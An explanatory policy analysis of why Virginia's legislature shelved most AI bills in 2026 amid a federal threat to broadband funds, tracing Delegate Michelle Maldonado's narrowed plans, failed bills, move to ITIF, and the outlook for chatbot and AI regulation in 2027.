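By 2026 Democrats controlled both chambers, and Democrat Abigail Spanberger had replaced Youngkin as governor. The House still rejected most of the session's AI bills or carried them over to 2027, and legislators disagreed about why.

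Hayes had the most say. He required an AI bill to pass three tests before it could leave his committee. It could not conflict with Virginia's consumer data protection law, cost the state significant money that the budget did not provide, or put the BEAD funds at risk. Only the BEAD test came from Washington. Hayes also told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology".

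Hayes said states had to address AI's harms because the federal government had no plan, and he promised new rules in time for 2027. He also applied the tests to his own bill on bots that buy up concert tickets, and had it withdrawn when a group that included the governor's office flagged it.

Senator Saddam Salim, a Fairfax Democrat, told VPM News in February that the concerns were "real" and that the threat to funding limited what a state could do. Hayes's committee had just shelved Salim's bill on health insurers' use of AI. He later told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving too slowly. He did not believe his bills would have cost Virginia any money, and thought the state could have sued if they had. He may have changed his mind, but both accounts could be true if legislators were using a real threat as an excuse.

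Delegate Tim Griffin, a Republican, would have opposed state rules with or without the order. Speaking in subcommittee against HB 797, one of the session's AI bills, he called fifty different state approaches unwise and described AI as an international arms race in which states with extra rules would lose investment, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Delegate Opposes House Bill 797 on AI Over Competitiveness Fears* (2026). He also cited the ice on Richmond's streets, which had kept him from walking from his hotel that morning, as a reason not to trust government with something as complicated as AI. Maldonado and her co-signers had already answered his argument about a patchwork of state laws in May 2025. Griffin said a federal package had begun to set some boundaries, but Congress had still not passed a national standard.

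Other Republicans were less worried about Washington than Hayes was. Senator Bill Stanley said Virginia makes "our own decisions for our children". Senator Tara Durant, whose chatbot bill Hayes's committee also held over, said children could not wait another day.

### What stopped the bills

VPM News found that most sponsors of the failed bills blamed the order and the risk to broadband money. Sponsors have an interest in blaming Washington rather than their own drafting, so Hayes is a better witness. He doubted the quality of many of the bills, yet at the February 23 hearing he gave the BEAD money as the reason to postpone Salim's bill. Delegate Sam Rasoul, a Democrat whose bill on AI in schools passed, is also a good witness. He told public radio that his bill fell far short of the mandate he wanted, and that the goal was "not to encroach on the EO".

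It is harder to judge whether the bills were badly drafted, because Hayes did not identify a specific flaw in any of them in these interviews. He may well have been right about some. Maldonado's own HB 2094 did not make clear whether it covered job applicants, and a committee chair should catch that kind of problem.

Legislators still had a choice despite the threat. Virginia's Senate faced the same order and passed both Salim's insurance bill and a chatbot bill similar to Maldonado's, which the House committee then held over. The Associated Press reported that legislators elsewhere introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that an Illinois bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers passed almost unanimously. Virginia did have more to lose than most states, with about 63% of its BEAD allocation left over, compared with about half for the program as a whole.

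The order was probably the immediate reason the House held over several of the bills. Hayes was cautious and preferred not to go first in any case, which probably made the threat more effective in Virginia than in many other states. Maldonado's phrase "chilling effect" fits this explanation, since it describes people holding back before anyone has punished them, but it doesn't account for Hayes's other two tests, which some of the bills might have failed anyway.

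### Whether any state has lost money

No state appears to have lost BEAD money over an AI law by mid-November 2026. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for listing onerous state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In June, the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. On June 30, NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

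But the states had not received the leftover money either. NTIA had put about $21 billion on hold nationwide, whether or not a state regulated AI. In September it announced that some of this money would go to a new round of broadband construction, and left other uses to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day it said this guidance would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month Warner and five other senators from both parties pressed the agency to release it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). By November 12 the states had lists of locations that might qualify for the new construction round, and about three months to settle challenges to them (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026).

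California is a partial test of the threat, because it has an AI transparency law that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had criticized. In early November it accepted its main BEAD grant. It still disputed the administration's conditions, but Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the dispute concerned net neutrality and phone companies' duty to serve everyone. That grant is for construction, so it does not settle what will happen to the leftover money. Virginia, which held back its AI bills partly to protect its share, was waiting for the same guidance as California.

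## What she planned to reintroduce and what became of it

"We will try again," Maldonado said on the public radio program 1A the week before the veto. Pluribus News reported that she was prepared to reintroduce HB 2094 the next year. By November 2025 she was planning a much narrower bill, but she does not seem to have filed it in the 2026 session. She left the House of Delegates in May 2026.

### The plan of November 2025

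On November 14, 2025, ten days after an election that gave Democrats full control of Virginia's state government, Maldonado described her plans to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm. She intended to introduce around a dozen technology bills, along with three on chatbots and legislation on the use of personal data to train AI. She also planned to bring back HB 2094, but only for health care. She said there would be "discussions of assessment impacts", presumably meaning impact assessments, and gave few other details.

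Health care is an odd focus for a revived HB 2094, because the original bill exempted much of the sector. A health care bill that kept those exemptions would have covered very little, so Maldonado would have had to write new rules for hospitals and insurers as well as cut the old bill down.

The work of JCOTS, of which she was a member, probably shaped her list, though she did not credit it in the interview. On November 5 the commission endorsed all seven legislative recommendations from its staff's study of AI in health care, according to JCOTS's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The study recommended legislation on transparency and disclosure. JCOTS staff had also given presentations on chatbots in August and on AI training data in September, so all three of her AI topics had come before the commission by early November.

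Her first priority was disclosure. She wanted people to understand "what's being collected, how it's being used" and whether they could keep their data from being used to train large language models. This is less ambitious than HB 2094. A hospital could meet a disclosure requirement by telling patients that it uses an algorithm, without checking whether the algorithm works worse for some groups of patients.

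She was also cautious about a private right of action, which consumer groups had wanted in HB 2094. "I think we have to be careful," she said, recalling that the last time Democrats had full control, they quickly passed a lot of legislation and then lost it. She thought such a right might be appropriate for chatbot companions and minors.

### Why she narrowed the plan

Youngkin's veto had stopped HB 2094, but Spanberger would replace him in January. Maldonado said she was changing her approach because of the threat from Washington, which had made legislators think about how to allow innovation while protecting "people, data, and privacy". She said this four weeks before Trump signed his executive order, when a new federal moratorium was still only under discussion.

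David Walton, a Fisher Phillips lawyer, was less worried. He thought a federal ban should not affect bills like hers, because they dealt with uses such as employment and not with competition with China. He was too optimistic, since the December order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Maldonado's caution was better founded, but limiting the bill to one sector would not have been enough, because a health-care bill could have contained the same kind of ban. Starting with disclosure was a better response.

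Alan Shark, a political scientist at George Mason University, said he would like to see HB 2094 itself reintroduced rather than a narrower bill, according to Royal Examiner's *Virginia Lawmaker Wants Guardrails for Minors Interacting With Chatbots*. He argued that it would press developers to keep documentation they could use to explain themselves if they were sued. This is a useful argument to put to businesses because it presents the paperwork as protection as well as a cost.

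### Her AI and data bills in 2026

Maldonado filed at least five bills for 2026 that dealt with AI or the data it uses, and none of them passed. *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026), a Virginia House of Delegates subcommittee agenda for February 4, gives the outcome of four. The House's agenda for another subcommittee's February 2 meeting covers the fifth, HB 669.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
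|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Limits on companion chatbots | Continued to 2027 on February 9; sent to JCOTS |
| HB 638 | Regulation of data brokers | Continued to 2027 on February 9 |
| HB 654 | Consent before a company processes biometric data | Tabled in subcommittee, 7 to 3, on February 4 |
| HB 668 | Mental health providers' use of AI | Tabled in subcommittee, 6 to 4, on February 4 |
| HB 669 | Chatbots that pose as licensed professionals | Tabled in an Appropriations subcommittee, 5 to 0, on February 11 |

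There appears to be no record that she filed the health-care version of HB 2094. It is not on either subcommittee agenda or on the list of bills that JCOTS received for study, though a health bill could have gone to a different committee. These records also contain no bill on AI training data, although HB 638 and HB 654 address related privacy questions.

The bill closest to her health-care plan was SB 586, Senator Salim's insurance bill, which Hayes's committee shelved. It would have required health insurers to show how they use AI to manage claims and barred them from relying on AI alone for decisions, Cardinal News reported. HB 2094 would have exempted many insurers and let companies automate decisions if they met its requirements, so Salim's bill was stricter on both points.

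HB 668 was also about health care, but it was much narrower than a health-care version of HB 2094 would have been. Before the session, Maldonado had said she wanted to limit what chatbots can say in therapy. She accepted that some startups were building companions to help people in therapy but said these could not replace a human. The subcommittee tabled her bill one day after the Senate passed its version, Senator Barbara Favola's SB 269, by 39 to 0. The House committee held over Favola's bill on March 2, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). The proposal therefore remains available for 2027 under Favola's name.

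HB 669 got further than the other four. The full technology committee approved it on February 9 and sent it to Appropriations, where a subcommittee tabled it two days later. The agenda gives no reason, but cost is the most likely one, given that the bill was stopped in Appropriations.

HB 635 was the most detailed of the five, judging by the summary in JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), the packet for the commission's May 6 meeting. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot in Virginia unless the chatbot was incapable of certain listed actions. Companies would also have had to display a permanent notice that the chatbot was not human, repeat this in pop-ups at set intervals, and have a protocol for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notice was for users of all ages, so the bill went beyond child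 safety.

Senator Durant's similar bill, SB 796, dealt specifically with minors and gave people harmed by a violation, or the parents of a harmed child, the right to sue. The Senate passed it 39 to 1. This was the one area where Maldonado had thought a private right of action might be appropriate, and the vote suggests that she was right to make the exception. It is weak evidence of whether senators would accept such a right in a bill on hiring or housing.

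In February, Maldonado told VPM News that she did not expect the AI bills to move forward that year. She hoped legislators could act in the "near future, not long away future".

### Auditors and HB 797

Maldonado told Fisher Phillips in November that industry had too few people with the skills to audit AI systems. She wanted government and companies to work together to develop an "independent capacity" for audits. She also said she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on parts of past legislation that seemed too onerous, including certain audit provisions.

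This plan also raises a practical objection to her own approach. If few people can audit AI systems, a law that requires audits will lead to delays or poor audits. HB 2094 avoided some of this difficulty by letting companies do their own impact assessments.

Delegate Hayes's HB 797 addressed part of the problem. Maldonado voted for it in subcommittee, and the House passed it 79 to 19 on February 16. As enacted, it orders the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study whether Virginia should create a framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI models and applications against safety standards. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) tells JCOTS to consider whether anyone can measure the risks, what standards exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If JCOTS favors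 a framework, it must also consider whether to license the verifiers and whether a state agency could run the licensing. JCOTS planned to hire a university for the research, and its report was due on November 1, 2026.

The study is a first step toward the auditors Maldonado wanted, but it is not about discrimination. The law refers to standards for preventing "personal injury and property damage", and a job applicant rejected by a biased program suffers neither. Someone who can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not know how to test whether a hiring program disadvantages women. Virginia could therefore license AI verifiers and still have nobody to do the checks that HB 2094 called for.

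### Her move to ITIF

Maldonado announced her resignation on May 5, 2026, in a letter dated May 4, according to Potomac Local's *Manassas Delegate Michelle Maldonado Resigns from Virginia House* (2026). The resignation took effect on May 31. Her term would have run until January 12, 2028, according to InsideNoVa's *Virginia Del. Michelle Maldonado to resign May 31*, so she left more than 19 months early.

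She explained the decision that afternoon in an interview with Dogwood (*Virginia delegate resigning for tech policy job; special election coming*). She wanted to be present for her two seriously ill parents and needed to return to full-time work, but had struggled to find an employer that would let her keep her seat. She said legislators' low pay had also made it harder to continue. She named a cryptocurrency law passed that year to protect people from scams as one of her achievements, so her wider technology program had some success. She said it was up to House Speaker Don Scott to call a special election for her seat, and she did not endorse a candidate.

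On June 1, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, announced that she had joined its Center for Data Innovation as associate director of AI policy. In the announcement, she said policymakers would need frameworks that "both address legitimate risks and support continued innovation".

The Center had criticized HB 2094. The Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI*, which welcomed Youngkin's veto, quotes the Center as saying that the bill would probably not have covered an insurer that used AI to decide on home loans, but would have covered a housing association that used AI to screen tenants. The Center concluded that a "bright line between them makes no sense" because both decisions affect access to housing and both sectors already faced anti-discrimination oversight.

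The criticism is partly fair, since HB 2094 did treat similar decisions differently depending on who made them. But legislators could have fixed the inconsistency just as easily by covering the insurer as by exempting the housing association. The objection applies more strongly to Maldonado's later plan, because a bill limited to health care would have covered neither.

ITIF also disagrees with the position Maldonado took against the moratorium as a delegate. On June 10, nine days after ITIF announced her appointment, her colleague Ash Johnson said that Congress had made a "mistake" when it removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, according to ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children’s Safety* (2026). Johnson's statement is not evidence that Maldonado has changed her mind.

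### What she has written since

Maldonado's ITIF staff page, *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, lists eight publications from June to early November 2026. Their subjects include copyright, the theft of AI models, data centers and employment statistics. None of the summaries mentions HB 2094 or gives a position on whether Congress should override state AI laws.

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 28, is the piece that bears most directly on her old bill. It discusses laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which several states define by the amount of computing used to train them. She argued that a fixed threshold would soon cover far too many models. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the usual threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wanted Congress to have a federal center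 develop a definition based on what models can do, partly because state definitions might diverge. A shared definition would make state laws more consistent, but it would not by itself stop states from regulating.

In the same article, Maldonado called discrimination, surveillance and data misuse a "separate, but important, layer" of regulation. Her examples included Colorado's statute on automated decision-making and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. So she has not dropped the subject or dismissed state laws on it. But she wrote that these rules apply to how people use a system "rather than how they build it". HB 2094 would also have imposed duties on developers, and in early 2025 she had said she was focusing on developers first. She may only have been describing the laws she listed. If she now thinks discrimination law should not apply to developers, that change matters, because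 a landlord who buys a screening program depends on its developer for information about how it works.

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026), published on August 3, has more in common with her defense of HB 2094. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Maldonado wanted Congress to write rules for such cases that later administrations could not easily reverse. In 2025 she had made the same argument against relying on Youngkin's executive order. She also wanted companies to have a set period to fix a problem before the government escalated, much as HB 2094 had allowed time to fix violations.

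Maldonado now proposed exemptions for small businesses, which HB 2094 lacked. These were for legitimate research and development, so they do not show what she would do for a small landlord or employer.

Her position on existing law may also have shifted. According to ITIF's summary, her June comments to the European Commission argued against limiting useful applications of AI to prevent harms that current law already covers. That resembles Youngkin's argument against HB 2094, which she had answered with "both-and". But the comments were about copyright, and she could consistently think existing law handles copying better than hidden discrimination.

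### Who could carry the idea in 2027

Hayes is the most important person to watch, because he chairs both JCOTS and the House committee that held over the 2026 bills. In May he promised new AI rules, with young people's use of chatbots particularly in mind, according to WVTF. *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026) reports that on October 13 he predicted Virginia would regulate AI in 2027.

Preparation is furthest along on chatbots. JCOTS considered Maldonado's HB 635 and Durant's SB 796 together and expanded an earlier staff paper to focus on companion chatbots and children. Its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, discussed the work with Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. In October, lawmakers approved chatbot regulation priorities focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health, according to Thompson (2026) in *Virginia lawmakers hope to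 change the way we chat with AI bots*. HB 635 therefore has a good chance of influencing a 2027 law, even though its sponsor has left.

The prospects for HB 2094's subject are less clear. On the day of Hayes's prediction, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's watchdog, called for more expertise, both to regulate the state government's own use of AI and to write AI laws, according to *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* (Dickens, 2026). That would help with the drafting problems Hayes had complained about. JLARC's assignment also included identifying areas outside government that might need state regulation, which could include hiring, lending and housing.

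JCOTS has been studying a "roadmap" for regulating new technologies, in which the state would consult on a rule, issue guidance, collect data on the results and then revise the rule. This resembles the "breathable and flexible" guardrails Maldonado had asked for. It could also address Youngkin's complaint about rigid frameworks, provided that consultation is not used as another reason to delay regulation.

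Governor Spanberger seems more open to regulation than Youngkin was. According to *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act* (lowkell, 2026), she urged Congress in September to act on AI's risks to privacy and jobs, and had recently set up a task force on the dangers of AI. Her request for federal action doesn't commit her to signing a state bill. During the 2026 session, her office had said that AI legislation should fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business and take account of the threat to broadband funding.

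Congress could also enact part of the idea. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, cosponsored the SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI in "consequential decision making". He also said that when insurers use AI, a qualified medical professional should immediately review a denial of treatment. His support suggests that notice and human review can appeal to Republicans as a national standard.

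Of the Virginia bills JCOTS received, Senator Stella Pekarsky's SB 365 is the closest to HB 2094. It would require developers of base AI models to disclose certain information in their terms of service, create a fund to help agencies enforce rules against AI misuse and bias, and limit the defenses available to companies whose systems cause harm. As JCOTS summarized it, the bill would not require landlords or employers to check a program for discrimination before using it. JCOTS planned only a short resource brief on the bill.
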